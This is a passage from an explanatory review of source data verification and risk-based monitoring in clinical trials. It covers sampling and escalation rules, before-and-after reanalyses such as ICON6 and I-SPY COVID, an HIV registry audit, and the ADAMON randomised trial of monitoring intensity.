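Even a plan with a clear percentage can leave monitors unsure what to do. Kelly, Hounsome and colleagues (2019), in *Ensuring trial conduct is consistent with trial design*, show that an instruction to verify 20% of the secondary outcome data has at least four meanings. A monitor could check:

- all the secondary outcomes for a fifth of the patients
- a fifth of the outcomes at each visit for every patient
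- all the outcomes at a fifth of each patient's visits
- all the outcomes at a fifth of the visits that have taken place so far.

Checking every value for a few participants can take about as many checks as checking a few values for every participant, but the two approaches find different things. In a trial with 30 participants, a monitor who reads six participants' records from beginning to end might notice that one of them had an illness that should have kept them out of the trial. A monitor who checks a few values for all 30 probably won't notice this, but could find a wrong value for any participant. The instruction "check eligibility" is also vague, because one monitor will look for a note that the participant met the criteria and another will read the participant's whole medical history.

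**Random selection** lets the sponsor estimate how common errors are among the unchecked participants, but it is poor at finding rare problems. Suppose three of the 30 participants at the invented site have a serious error in their key data. A random sample of six will include at least one of them about half the time, and a sample of 15 will include at least one 89% of the time. If only one participant has an error, the chances are 20% and 50%. These figures assume that the monitor recognises the error on seeing it.

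The monitor fully checks only one participant in 30, so the 900 values that aren't key are checked for that person alone. If the site records something wrongly for everyone, that participant's record will contain the mistake. If it does so for one participant in ten, the monitor has a 10% chance of seeing it. Some of the monitors in Basel worried about missing systematic errors, although they blamed the long gaps between visits.

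Another design spreads these checks more widely. *A risk-based monitoring approach to source data monitoring and documenting monitoring findings* (2024) combines a fixed list of variables with a random draw, first of participants and then of variables. Any value might then be checked, so site staff can't safely neglect variables that aren't on the list.

Software can randomly select the participants whose data will be verified. Oracle's *How are subjects randomly selected for targeted source data verification?* gives the example of a site where monitors verify the first three participants and 25% of the rest, which would mean about ten people at the invented site. The sponsor shouldn't treat the first three as a random sample when estimating the error rate. But checking them makes sense, because site staff who have misread the protocol will keep making the same mistake until someone points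 it out.

Some trials let sites and monitors choose which participants' data to check. In I-SPY COVID, an American trial of drugs for severe Covid-19, monitors eventually settled on checking at least 10% of participants or two per site, whichever was more, and only their medium- and high-risk forms. Sites and monitors chose the participants without formal guidance, according to Abbasi, Liu and colleagues (2025) in *Systematic data capture reduces the need for source data verification*. There is no sign that sites picked their tidiest records, but they could have, so the error rate in the sample is an unreliable guide to the error rate in the unchecked data.

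In **targeted selection**, the sponsor chooses which data to verify because they are important or look wrong. This finds more of the errors that matter for the same effort, if the sponsor guessed correctly where they would be. It can't show how accurate the data that weren't selected are.

ECRIN also describes an extreme version, in which monitors verify most critical data only when a computer check or a medical reviewer has already raised a query. They still verify all the critical data that computers can't assess, such as eligibility. Nobody had tested the method when ECRIN wrote about it. An obvious weakness is that a wrong but plausible date of death may raise no query, so monitors would not check it.

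**Site-tiered selection**, as in K2, directs more monitoring to sites that seem worse, which works if a site's problems are visible. In the German scheme, a site is first judged on one or two participants, and that judgement doesn't have to be revised for a year. A site that starts well and then loses its best nurse could therefore stay on the light plan for months, unless central monitoring detects the change.

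The choice of warning signs also matters. Leukes, Hella and colleagues (2024), in *Study protocol*, describe a trial of tuberculosis testing at 29 clinics in Mozambique and Tanzania that focuses its site monitoring on clinics with high query rates and low enrolment. Low enrolment may well signal trouble at a small clinic, but by that measure Roger Poisson's hospital in Montreal would have looked like one of the best sites in its network.

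A plan can combine all three methods, and K2 does. It tiers the sites, targets the key data, and draws the participants at random.

### Deciding when to check more

A partial verification plan is safe only if monitors check more data when they find problems. Before anyone sees the results, the sponsor should set a rule for when this happens. Otherwise, people can always dismiss a bad sample as bad luck.

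At each monitoring visit in the tuberculosis trial, the monitor randomly picks three to five of the participants who have enrolled since the last visit and checks all their key variables. If any one participant's data lead to more than five queries, the monitor randomly picks more participants to check.

Monitors can apply this rule without a statistician, which matters when they have 29 clinics to cover. But it applies to each participant separately, so six queries for one participant would trigger extra checks, while 25 spread evenly across five participants would not. A second limit, on the total for the whole sample, would fix this. The protocol also doesn't specify how many more participants to pick, so two monitors could respond quite differently to the same result.

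Other rules apply to whole sites. In the German scheme, a site that develops noticeable problems moves from 20% to 50% at its next review, and monitors make extra visits if central monitoring finds irregularities. The Liverpool unit uses missing primary outcomes as one of its triggers. In its example, the unit contacts a site where more than 5% of participants lack a primary outcome, and visits if the problem persists in the next monitoring report. Tudur Smith and colleagues suggest taking this threshold from the allowance for missing data in the trial's sample size calculation.

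A more formal approach comes from factory inspection. The sponsor chooses an acceptable error rate, then calculates how many patient visits to check and how many errors to tolerate. *Efficient Source Data Verification Using Statistical Acceptance Sampling* (2016) simulated a strategy in which monitors inspected everything if a sample had too many errors. It found that the strategy could greatly reduce the workload while keeping data quality acceptable. But slightly less than half of the inspected entries were in the samples. The rest came from the full inspections that followed, so a sponsor that budgets only for the samples could face more than twice the work it planned.

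A smaller step also lets a sponsor act on fairly weak evidence. Moving the invented site from the 20% plan to the 50% plan requires 900 more checks, whereas moving it to full verification requires 28,470 more. If the smaller step turns out to be a response to a false alarm, little work is wasted. If the only alternative to 20% is 100%, the sponsor will be strongly tempted to set the threshold high or explain away a bad result.

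Monitors also need to know how to handle the particular error they found. Suppose the site recorded the endpoint date wrongly for two of the six sampled participants. If the monitor corrects only those two dates, about eight of the other 24 participants probably still have wrong ones. Staff need retraining to prevent further mistakes, but that won't correct the dates they have already entered. The monitor should check that date for the other 24 participants, which takes only one check each, before anyone decides whether the site needs more verification overall.

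## How much does full verification change, and does it alter trial results?

Partial verification always leaves some errors in the database that a full check would have removed. How much this matters depends on how many errors remain and whether they change the trial's result. Researchers have mostly studied this by comparing the data from a finished or nearly finished trial with the medical records, then rerunning the analysis. Such studies are rare because hardly anyone wants to pay to check a trial twice. Two of the best exist only because a drug company or a funder wanted a lightly monitored trial checked afterward.

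### How many values change

The largest count comes from TransCelerate, the drug industry consortium. *Evaluating Source Data Verification as a Quality Control Measure in Clinical Trials* (Sheetz, Wilson and colleagues, 2014) used the software company Medidata's records of 1,168 completed trials from 53 sponsors. Only 3.7% of values changed after the site first entered them. Automatic queries, such as those flagging an impossible date, prompted changes to 1.4% of values, SDV to 1.1%, and other reviews to 1.2%. In cancer trials, SDV prompted changes to 2.7% of values.

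At the invented site in the last section, with 30 participants and 1,000 values each, 1.1% would be 330 corrections. Sheetz and colleagues call the effect of SDV on data quality negligible, but that depends on which 330 values were corrected, and the researchers could not separate critical values from the rest. They also had to infer from timing which changes came from SDV. They counted a correction if it followed a monitor's query, or if it came soon after the monitor verified that visit and nobody else had raised a query. Some of these corrections probably came from SDR. The figures also leave out errors that the monitors missed.

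Seven of the ten authors worked for drug companies and three for Medidata. TransCelerate had published a method for reducing SDV the year before, so it was testing its own advice. These ties may explain the confident wording, but they are no reason to doubt the counts.

Andersen, Byrjalsen and colleagues (2015), in *Impact of source data verification on data quality in clinical trials*, measured the errors that remained after monitoring in three phase 3 trials with 2,566 participants. An appendix to Hamidi and colleagues' review, *Appendix 3 Research Design and Context Detail for Included Quantitative Articles*, gives the details. During the trials, which were in osteoarthritis and osteoporosis, monitors verified all data for a quarter of the participants and for the first ten at each site. For everyone else, they verified only eligibility, consent, the first adverse event, all serious adverse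 events, and the drug supply. Once the databases were final, trained staff returned to the sites and compared every value, more than 3 million in total, with the source.

About 0.45% of the values contained errors, which is about 14,600 errors, and every site had some. The rate was 0.27% for data that monitors had fully verified and 0.53% for data under partial source data verification. Full verification therefore roughly halved the error rate, but it took about 370 checks to avoid each error.

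The comparison wasn't randomised. If sites make more mistakes with their first few participants, as seems likely, then the fully verified group had more errors to begin with and the study underestimates the effect of full SDV. The second check was also SDV, so it couldn't reveal errors that both rounds missed. Hamidi and colleagues found no study that measured the accuracy of SDV in absolute terms. The trials had a commercial sponsor. The EU Clinical Trials Register lists Nordic Bioscience, a Danish company, as sponsor of the osteoporosis trial, and the company posts the study's abstract on its website.

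In I-SPY COVID, an American trial of drugs for severe Covid-19, nobody did any SDV while patients were enrolling. After the trial had closed all its drug arms, BARDA, a US government agency that had helped fund it, asked for extensive checking. Monitors verified at least some data for 333 of the 1,111 patients, and Abbasi and colleagues report that 1,234 of 340,532 values changed (0.36%). The share changed because of SDV is probably lower, since this figure includes every change anyone made to those values during the seven months of checking.

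So I-SPY COVID's unverified data seem to have been about as accurate as the osteoporosis and osteoarthritis data were after monitoring. I-SPY COVID's sites weren't necessarily better at recording data, because the two studies counted errors differently. They did have help from a short checklist that staff filled in for each patient every day, and some hospitals sent laboratory results and medication records to the database automatically. At the hospitals that adopted automatic transfer, the error rate was 0.37% before the change and 0.29% after.

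Two error rates that often appear alongside these figures measure only how well the database matched the paper forms. They come from ICON6, a trial of the drug cediranib in women whose ovarian cancer had come back. *Impact of retrospective data verification to prepare the ICON6 trial* (Embleton-Thirsk, Deane and colleagues, 2019) reports rates of 0.47% for the data behind the main result and 0.18% for supporting data. If a nurse copied the wrong date from the notes onto the form and a clerk typed it as written, it did not count as an error.

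Monitors also compared the forms with the medical records and raised 3,253 queries, or 6.7 per patient. But the contractor that did this work never gave the trial's staff a summary of what changed, so there is no published error rate for the step that SDV is supposed to check.

*Quantifying Data Quality for Clinical Trials Using Electronic Data Capture* reports that error rates are lowest when databases are compared with forms, while published audits against source records average 976 errors per 10,000 values, or nearly 10%. That average is more than 20 times the rate in Andersen and colleagues' trials. Part of the gap must come from how each study defines an error, and part from what it treats as the source. A site that records its results on a trial worksheet and then copies them has far fewer chances to make errors than one that extracts them from hospital notes.

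### What happened to the main results

The British trial in advanced cancer is the best test because its result was borderline. Between 2006 and 2007, monitors checked the important data for all 533 patients at 75 sites and entered their findings in a separate database. Tudur Smith and colleagues then cut off both databases at the same date so that later events couldn't create false differences.

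The trial compared the treatments using the hazard ratio, the death rate in one group divided by the rate in the other. It was 1.18, meaning that patients on the standard treatment had a death rate about 18% higher than those on the new one. Source data verification (SDV) raised the number of recorded deaths from 469 to 498, but the hazard ratio stayed at 1.18. The p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the treatments were equally good, fell from 0.068 to 0.064. The usual threshold for statistical significance is 0.05, so a fairly small shift could have turned an unsuccessful trial into a successful one.

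ICON6 was much less fragile. The UK's Medical Research Council (MRC) sponsored it as an academic trial with light, mostly central monitoring. AstraZeneca had stopped making cediranib after it failed in other cancers, but restarted production and decided to apply for approval when ICON6 gave a positive result. It expected regulators to want more checking than the trial had done. Staff from a contractor spent 594 visit days at 63 sites over seven months. They fully verified the data for 97% of the patients they set out to check and couldn't retrieve the notes for the rest.

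The main outcome was the time until the cancer grew or the patient died. Verification changed the timing of this outcome for 34 patients, but the hazard ratio was 0.57 both before and after verification. A ratio below 1 favours the new drug.

| Outcome | Before SDV | After SDV | A different check |
|---|---|---|---|
| British trial: death (hazard ratio) | 1.18 (0.99–1.42) | 1.18 (0.99–1.41) | Death registry: 1.18 (0.99–1.40) |
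| British trial: cancer growth or death (hazard ratio) | 1.29 (1.08–1.54) | 1.30 (1.09–1.54) | – |
| British trial: tumour shrinkage (odds ratio) | 2.45 (1.49–4.04) | 1.67 (1.04–2.68) | – |
| ICON6: cancer growth or death (hazard ratio) | 0.57 (0.45–0.74) | 0.57 (0.44–0.73) | Independent review of scans: 0.64 (0.49–0.83) |

The brackets give 95% confidence intervals. In the British trial, figures above 1 favour the new treatment, while in ICON6 figures below 1 do.

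Verification did change which measure ICON6 reported as its main result. The statisticians had planned to report the hazard ratio unless a test suggested that the drug's effect varied over time, in which case they would report the average time gained. Before verification, the test gave a p-value of 0.024, so they used the average. After verification corrected a few dozen dates, the p-value was 0.062, so they switched to the hazard ratio. Both measures favoured the drug, so the switch made little difference in this trial.

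In I-SPY COVID, source data verification changed the recorded day of recovery for nine patients, by one to seven days. It didn't change any death to a recovery or the reverse, and it didn't change the conclusion about any drug. All three changes among patients on a trial drug moved recovery later, while four of the six among control patients moved it earlier. Doctors in this trial knew who was getting which drug, and this is the pattern you would expect if their records slightly favoured the drugs. But with nine patients it would also arise by chance about one time in eight, so it is only a reason to check for the same pattern in larger trials.

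The fact that verification didn't change the conclusions is weaker evidence than it sounds for two of these three trials. ICON6 had an initial p-value of about 0.00001, which a few errors would not have overturned. I-SPY COVID was designed to detect large benefits, and it stopped ten of its 11 drugs because they had little prospect of showing one. Verification would have changed those conclusions only if it had uncovered a large benefit that everyone had missed.

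The people who ran these trials also wrote the studies. Staff of the MRC's trials unit had chosen the light monitoring and then had to help with the extra checking, whose burden they call difficult to justify. The I-SPY COVID study was written by the trial's investigators and its sponsor, Quantum Leap Healthcare Collaborative, who designed the system they were evaluating. Academics ran the British trial with money from Cancer Research UK and had chosen to do the SDV themselves to strengthen their conclusions.

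Sites may take more care when they expect a monitor to visit. Before-and-after studies can't measure this effect, because checking old data doesn't show what sites would have done if they hadn't expected a visit. Trials that randomly assign sites to more or less monitoring, covered in the next section, come closer to measuring it.

### Why random errors mostly cancel out

Suppose 500 patients get a new drug and 500 get a placebo, and tumours shrink in 30% of the first group and 20% of the second. If the sites record a random 1% of these outcomes the wrong way round, the recorded rates become, on average, 30.4% and 20.6%, and the difference falls from 10 percentage points to 9.8. In general, if a fraction *e* of yes-or-no outcomes is wrong in both groups, the expected difference shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2*e*.

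Random errors in measurements make the difference between the treatment groups' averages less precise, but they don't shrink it. Suppose blood pressure varies between patients with a standard deviation of 15, and 1% of the readings contain a random error with a standard deviation of 30. The errors add 0.01 × 30² = 9 to a variance of 15² = 225, or 4%. Enrolling about 4% more patients would make up for this, and might well be cheaper than verifying all the readings.

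*Statistical Considerations for Trials in Adjuvant Treatment of Colorectal Cancer* takes the general view that random errors play almost no part in biasing sufficiently large randomised trials. Sheetz and colleagues also cite a 2007 study in which transcription errors in up to 5% of the source data had no significant effect on a trial's outcome.

In the British trial, SDV changed the calculated time to cancer growth or death for 132 patients, a quarter of the total. One patient's time fell by 13 months and another's rose by nearly as much. But the changes went in both directions and were similar in the two groups, and the hazard ratio moved by 0.01. The 29 missing deaths were also balanced, with 15 in the control group and 14 in the other.

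Errors that consistently favor one treatment can distort the result more. If sites got only five outcomes wrong among the 1,000 invented patients, but all five were patients on the new drug wrongly recorded as having responded, the difference would rise from 10 points to 11. There are half as many errors as before, but they change the difference five times as much and make the drug look more effective than it is.

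Errors can distort results for rare events even more easily. If ten patients on the drug and five on placebo have a dangerous side effect, and sites fail to report five of the ten, the excess disappears. The overall error rate would be 0.5%, which is excellent by the standards of most of the studies above.

Even perfectly random errors can do harm, because they tend to make the two treatments look more alike. In a trial meant to show that a new drug is better, this works against the company, so it has a reason to prevent them. In a non-inferiority trial, the same errors can help an inferior drug to pass. None of the before-and-after studies with reanalysed results covered a non-inferiority trial.

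### Tumour scans and blood pressure

Tumour shrinkage in the British trial is the one result that SDV clearly changed. A patient counted as responding if the measured tumours disappeared or shrank by at least 30% on a scan. In the original data, 56 of 267 patients responded on the new treatment, compared with 26 of 266 in the control group. After SDV, the numbers were 51 and 33. The odds ratio, which compares the odds of responding in the two groups, fell from 2.45 to 1.67. The new treatment still looked better, but by much less, and the p-value rose from 0.0003 to 0.03.

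Reading a scan requires judgement, unlike copying a date. Of the 460 scans with a classification in both databases, 62 (13.5%) were classified differently, whereas dates of death differed for only 2.4% of patients. Doctors at the sites knew who was getting the new treatment and may have judged those patients' scans too favourably. But a clinician who didn't know the treatments had also reviewed all the scans, and among patients with a result in both databases, the two treatment groups had similar shares of upgrades and downgrades.

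Missing scans look like a better explanation. The original database had no usable scan for 126 control patients and 100 patients on the new treatment, and the analysis counted them all as non-responders. SDV cut these numbers to 103 and 95. Tudur Smith and colleagues write that the additional scans were spread similarly across the groups. That may be true of the additional scans as a whole, but based on the published counts, the monitors supplied a first result for 29 control patients and only 14 on the new treatment.

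We still don't know which odds ratio is closer to the truth. The monitors found 125 scans that were missing from the original database, but missed 35 that it contained. Some of the 125 were probably not part of the trial's schedule. The monitors may also have lacked the medical knowledge to classify scans properly. The researchers suggest tracking which scans are due and having an independent committee read them without knowing which treatment each patient received. That seems right, since a trial office can list the patients with no scan without sending anyone to a hospital.

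In ICON6, at least six independent radiologists reread the scans without knowing which treatment each patient had received, and the hazard ratio went from 0.57 to 0.64. In the main comparison, they decided that 21 patients whose cancer had progressed according to the local doctors hadn't met the criteria. This was partly because local doctors could also declare progression when a patient's general condition got worse. The drug still clearly worked, but rereading the scans changed the estimate of its effect. The 594 days of visits for SDV, which could confirm only that the form matched the local doctor's opinion, had not changed it.

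The visits did find a systematic error in the recorded side effects. In both phases of treatment, the worst grade of high blood pressure rose after verification for 12% of patients and fell for none. The standard grading scale had changed in 2009, after 71 of the 486 patients had joined. The old scale based the grade largely on whether the patient needed different treatment, whereas a single reading of 140 over 90 was enough for grade 2 on the new one. Many doctors kept grading the old way and left such readings off the form.

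Embleton-Thirsk and colleagues found no sign that this favoured either treatment. A systematic error that affects both groups equally can leave the comparison between them intact but still give a wrong estimate of how often patients get high blood pressure. How much this matters is debatable, as some of the readings probably came from patients who were nervous in the clinic. Checking a small sample would find this sort of error, because doctors at many sites were making it for the same reason.

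### Events that nobody reported

Monitors seem to be more useful for finding missing events than for correcting values. In the typical trial studied by Sheetz and colleagues, sites entered 7.5% of adverse events (any medical problems that arise during a trial) within a day of the monitor first verifying the relevant visit, and 11.8% within a week. For SAEs, it was 1.7% and 3.6%. Sites would have entered some of these anyway, for example because a laboratory result had only just arrived. Still, 7.5 to 11.8% is much more than the 1.1% of values corrected. This is the paper's best argument for site visits, though the paper is mostly against them.

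Missing entries are harder to check than incorrect ones. Software can flag a missing blood pressure reading if the visit required one, but it cannot show whether an empty adverse event form means that the patient had no adverse events or that staff did not record them.

I-SPY COVID used a daily checklist to avoid this problem. Staff had to answer each day whether the patient had a blood clot in the lung, a collapsed lung or one of several other complications, so they recorded an explicit "no" when a complication was absent. Retrospective SDV led sites to fill in 11 new adverse event forms, but nine of those events were already elsewhere in the database. The other two were a mild heart attack and a severe stomach or bowel bleed, and investigators judged that neither came from a trial drug. The patients checked already had 198 adverse events on record. Staff saw these very sick hospital patients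 every day. A checklist would probably work less well for people who live at home and visit a clinic every three months.

In the British trial, the monitors found 36 serious adverse events that the original database lacked but failed to record 29 that it contained, so their version can't be treated as complete either. The mismatches affected 33 control patients and 20 on the new treatment. Tudur Smith and colleagues wonder whether doctors watch patients on an experimental drug more closely and report more of their problems, which would make the new treatment look more dangerous than it is.

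The monitors also confirmed the eligibility of four patients whom the trial's own staff had already identified as ineligible. One had the wrong type of cancer. The other three had a scan outside the 30 days allowed before randomisation, an error a computer could have found by comparing the dates.

Unverified data can also omit deaths, which is a more serious error. The appendix to Hamidi and colleagues' review describes a 2005 study of a European registry of surgery for congenital heart defects, covering 1,703 patients. The verified and unverified data didn't differ significantly overall, but the unverified data lacked seven deaths. That omission would matter to anyone using such a registry to compare hospitals' death rates.

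Sheetz and colleagues also asked drug companies what their auditors had found. Eight companies reported 1,376 major or critical findings between January 2012 and May 2014. They attributed 11% to SDV and 39% to SDR, so the paper recommends moving effort from SDV to SDR. This is plausible, but the figures can't really support it. Companies at the time were verifying most of their data, so monitors had already removed many copying errors that auditors would otherwise have found.

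By the paper's counts, nine of the 157 SDV-related findings were critical, or nearly 6%. The paper reports this share as less than 1%, but that is the nine findings' share of all 1,376 findings.

### An HIV registry where the results moved

The main counterexample comes from CCASAnet, a network of HIV clinics in Latin America and the Caribbean. The clinics provide ordinary care rather than running a randomised trial, and they send their records to a coordinating centre at Vanderbilt University, where researchers study patients' outcomes. According to *Measuring the Quality of Observational Study Data*, an earlier study of HIV research data, routine records like these don't get the strict quality control that is usual in trials.

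In 2013 and 2014, teams from Vanderbilt visited nine sites and checked the records of 250 randomly chosen patients. *The impact of data quality and source data verification on epidemiologic inference* (Giganti, Shepherd and colleagues, 2019) reports that 17.1% of the 14,489 values they checked were missing, different from the source or impossible to verify. These problems affected 49% of the dates of clinical events, such as AIDS-defining illnesses, and six of the 24 dates of death.

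The teams told each site what had gone wrong and asked some sites to re-enter the worst variables for all their patients. Two years later, the researchers repeated their analyses on the new database, leaving out everything after the date of the old one. The estimated share of patients who died within three years of starting HIV drugs rose from 6.9% to 8.7%. The share with an AIDS-defining illness rose from 18.6% to 20.5%.

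The biggest change was in a hazard ratio. In the old data, patients who had AIDS before starting treatment went on to have an AIDS-defining illness at 7.55 times the rate of other patients. In the new data it was 2.04 times, and the two confidence intervals do not overlap. A doctor would advise a patient quite differently depending on which estimate was right.

SDV doesn't account for all of this. The sites had also added 3,147 patients from the earlier period. When the researchers kept only the patients in both databases, the difference in deaths mostly disappeared, although the AIDS figure still rose, from 18.6% to 20.9%. The network had also changed the variables it used to record AIDS at enrolment, which could explain some of the fall from 7.55 to 2.04. And the records might have improved over two years without any audit. Giganti and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the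 audit's effect from other improvements. They belong to the network whose audits they assessed, and they recommend more auditing, so their interest is the opposite of TransCelerate's.

Even so, there are good reasons to expect verification to matter more in this network than in a randomised trial. The network was estimating how often events occur, and every missing event lowers the estimate. A randomised comparison is partly protected because events tend to go missing from both arms. The network's patients were not randomised into similar groups, and sicker patients may well have had messier records than healthier ones.

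The network had audited its clinics' data once before, in 2008 and 2009, but that audit left out the clinical events. The variables it did cover tended to have fewer errors this time, perhaps because sites had fixed what the first auditors found. The cancer trials, by contrast, all had automatic data checks or central reviews before full SDV began. They show that full SDV adds little after those checks, but they are much weaker evidence about data that nobody has checked.

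### What the money bought

The cheapest of these exercises took place in ProtecT, a British trial of three treatments for prostate cancer, which had no SDV in its original plan. Academics at Bristol and other universities ran both the trial and the evaluation. Two of the trial's data managers visited nine hospitals and filled in new forms from the notes of 161 randomly chosen participants, without seeing the original forms. *Evaluation of source data verification in a multicentre cancer trial (PROTECT)* (Lane, Davis and colleagues, 2013) reports that this took 51 minutes and cost £63 per participant, before overheads. It doesn't report how many errors were found or whether any trial result changed. The exercise did show that hospitals were recording the same things in different ways, and the trial improved its forms as a result.

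At the other extreme, the sponsor and sites of I-SPY COVID spent an estimated 61,073 hours and $6.1 million on checking data from 333 patients. That is about $18,000 per patient, $18 per value checked, and nearly $5,000 per value changed. The time averages 11 minutes per value checked, which suggests that most of it wasn't spent comparing values. The total includes training monitors, travelling, meeting sites and writing reports, and the sites' share comes from a survey that relied on people's memories. The sponsor had to set up the programme from nothing two years late, so a routine one would probably be cheaper.

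ICON6 falls in between. Its staff estimate that preparing the data was the trial team's main job for two years, equivalent to 4.5 full-time people, plus outside contractors.

In the British trial, the researchers checked deaths much more cheaply by sending patients' names, dates of birth and health service numbers to the national death registry. This cost about £2,000, compared with £21,400 for checking survival by SDV, not counting the hospitals' time in either case. The registry had a record of one death that both the original database and the monitors had missed. In 53 cases, its records differed from the monitors' findings on the date of death or on whether the patient had died at all, and the researchers thought the registry was more likely to be right. However, the registry check failed to confirm four deaths that the sites later confirmed.

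The saving would have been about £19,400. Tudur Smith and colleagues suggest that money for site visits might sometimes be better spent on enrolling more patients, and that this could have been true here. The trial had too few patients, and it ended with a p-value of 0.064 after every important value had been checked.

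## Do sites monitored less end up with more serious errors?

To measure how monitoring changes what sites do, researchers have to randomly assign sites to different amounts of monitoring, then count the serious errors that remain. The German group whose scheme appears above did this in ADAMON, which was, as far as they knew, the first fully published trial to compare monitoring strategies.

### How ADAMON worked

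Brosteanu and colleagues randomised 213 sites in 11 academic trials, 104 to extensive monitoring and 109 to reduced, risk-adapted monitoring. At the extensively monitored sites, monitors verified every value for every patient. At the others, they checked every patient's consent and key data for a sample of patients. The researchers randomised whole sites because a monitor who finds a mistake retrains the staff, which affects all the patients there.

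ADAMON compared a lot of monitoring with a moderate amount, and had no group without any. *Hand-suture versus stapling for closure of loop ileostomy*, the protocol of one of the 11 trials, describes the reduced monitoring. A monitor trained the staff at an opening visit, kept in regular contact by phone or e-mail, and came back to verify consent, eligibility, treatment, endpoints and SAEs. Every trial also had at least basic central monitoring at all its sites.

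Auditors then went through the patients' files, usually in pairs. They came from institutions with no part in the trial, didn't know which kind of monitoring a site had received, and had no access to the monitors' reports. A manual for each trial listed the faults that counted as major. The auditors counted only faults that were still there, so a fault that a monitor had found and the site had fixed didn't count.

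Independent auditors were necessary because monitors who check more data will record more problems, even at an equally good site. Monitors also differ from one another. At Basel's university hospital, von Niederhäusern and colleagues noticed that the pattern of findings often changed when a new monitor took over a project.

The audits took 523 working days and covered 1,618 patients at 156 sites. Most of the sites that weren't audited had recruited nobody or had fewer than three patients. The researchers were testing a scheme they had invented, so it helps that the auditors didn't know which group each site was in. But staff at all the sites knew an audit was coming, which may have made both groups more careful and narrowed any difference between them.

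### How to read a non-inferiority result

Two methods aren't necessarily equally good just because a study finds no significant difference between them, since a small study can miss even a large difference. To show that a cheaper method is acceptable, researchers decide in advance how much worse it could be before they would reject it. This limit is called the non-inferiority margin. They call the cheaper method non-inferior if even the worst end of the confidence interval for the difference is better than the margin.

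ADAMON's main outcome was the share of patients with at least one major finding. The researchers expected about 7% under extensive monitoring and were willing to accept 12% under reduced monitoring, which is five more patients in every 100 than expected under extensive monitoring.

They set the margin in log-odds because they expected some trials to have many more findings than others. The odds of a finding are the share of patients with one divided by the share without. Going from 7% to 12% of patients multiplies the odds by about 1.8. The margin was the natural logarithm of that ratio, about 0.6. A positive difference in log-odds means that more patients had findings under reduced monitoring.

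The estimated effect was −0.04, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.40 to 0.33. Since 0.33 is well below 0.60, reduced monitoring passed.

However, the expected rate of 7% was far too low. Auditors found major faults in 64.2% of patients at the extensively monitored sites and 59.2% at the others. Starting from 64%, a margin of 0.60 would allow a rise to about 77%, or 12 more patients in every 100, rather than the five more it allowed at 7%. The interval rules out a rate above about 71% at the less monitored sites, or seven more in every 100. With a fixed margin of five percentage points, ADAMON would have narrowly failed.

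Brosteanu and colleagues point out that any benefit of extensive monitoring is small compared with the overall rate of findings. They calculate a benefit of at most 8.2 percentage points in a trial where about half the patients have findings. This defence is reasonable, because seven extra patients with findings matter less when added to 64 than when added to seven. A sponsor that considers every one of these findings serious might still want to avoid the extra ones.

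### What the auditors found

The adjusted estimate, which compares sites only within the same trial, shows almost no advantage for reduced monitoring. Reduced monitoring did better in six trials and worse in five. Its five-point advantage in the raw percentages is misleading because the trials contributed different numbers of patients to the two groups. One trial with few findings supplied 107 patients from extensively monitored sites and 212 from sites with reduced monitoring, while a trial in which nearly everyone had a finding supplied 74 and 31.

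The gap was large in some trials. In one, 27.5% of patients at extensively monitored sites had a major finding, compared with 49.0% at sites monitored less. But that trial had only 13 audited sites, and the gap varied across all 11 trials no more than chance could explain.

The table gives the raw shares of patients with each kind of major finding.

| Kind of major finding | Extensive monitoring | Reduced monitoring |
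|---|---|---|
| Consent | 16.2% | 13.8% |
| Eligibility | 22.0% | 19.1% |
| Treatment | 27.8% | 22.6% |
| Endpoint assessment | 29.7% | 22.7% |
| SAE reporting | 18.4% | 18.1% |
| Any of these | 64.2% | 59.2% |

After adjustment, the researchers found no sign of a difference in any of the five areas, and each confidence interval stayed within the margin.

These separate results matter because the combined outcome could easily hide a problem. Suppose 55% of patients have some fault that monitoring can't influence, and reducing monitoring raises the share with a dangerous fault from 5% to 10%. If the two faults are unrelated, the share of patients with any fault rises only from about 57% to about 60%, which would have counted as non-inferior in ADAMON.

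Many of the findings weren't very dangerous. Of the 292 about consent, 180 concerned the date beside the patient's signature, which was missing, late or in someone else's handwriting. The auditors found no evidence that anyone had joined a trial without knowing it. Other faults sound worse. In 227 cases staff ignored a rule for changing the treatment, and in 166 the test needed to decide whether to change it was done late or not at all. In 95 cases nobody assessed an endpoint at all.

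The auditors used strict definitions so that they would judge consistently, and Brosteanu and colleagues accept that some findings were breaches of a rule's wording that did not defeat its purpose. This helps explain how one trial had major findings in 67 of its 68 audited patients. That trial provides almost no evidence about monitoring, because there was hardly any room for one group to do worse than the other.

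### Serious adverse events that nobody reported

The clearest hint that extensive monitoring did some good comes from a result that the main outcome obscures. The auditors counted an SAE as a major finding whether the site had reported it late or never reported it. A late report is a fault, but the sponsor still eventually learns what happened to the patient.

Of the SAEs that sites reported late or never reported, 23 of 128 (18%) went unreported at sites with extensive monitoring, compared with 50 of 162 (31%) at sites with reduced monitoring. These percentages exclude SAEs reported on time. Per 100 audited patients, there were 3.0 unreported SAEs under extensive monitoring and 5.8 under reduced monitoring. The rates of late reports were much closer, at 13.9 and 13.0.

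Chance could still explain the gap between 18% and 31%. A gap that large would arise by chance only about one time in 80 if the events were independent, but they aren't, because one careless site can fail to report several. The raw counts also aren't adjusted for the different mix of trials in each group.

But extensive monitoring could have this effect for an obvious reason. A monitor who goes through every patient's notes will sometimes find a hospital admission that the site forgot to report, and the site then reports it late. If the monitor checks only a sample of patients, they may never open that patient's notes. Brosteanu and colleagues also interpret the result this way. It fits with drug company data analysed by Sheetz and colleagues, in which sites often added missing adverse events soon after a monitor's visit.

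A sponsor that cuts verification therefore has reason to look for unreported SAEs another way, even though ADAMON's overall result supports cutting it.

### Why more monitoring changed so little

Monitors at the extensive sites recorded problems for 61.6% of the audited patients, compared with 33.3% at the other sites, because they looked at more patients. Among patients whom monitors had checked in all five areas, the rates were similar, at 62.0% for the extensive sites and 64.1% for the others.

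Monitors who checked a sample of patients therefore reached about the same conclusion about how well sites followed the rules as monitors who checked every patient. The comparison is imperfect because separate teams of monitors handled the two groups, and one team may have been stricter. Still, a problem that affects six patients in ten will show up in almost any sample, so a sponsor can find out whether a trial has widespread problems without checking every patient.

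Most of ADAMON's findings were about what staff had or hadn't done. Verification can correct a wrongly copied value, but if staff forget a blood test before a round of chemotherapy, it is too late to do the test when a monitor notices six weeks later. Brosteanu and colleagues conclude that SDV and queries could neither have prevented most of these faults nor repaired them afterwards.

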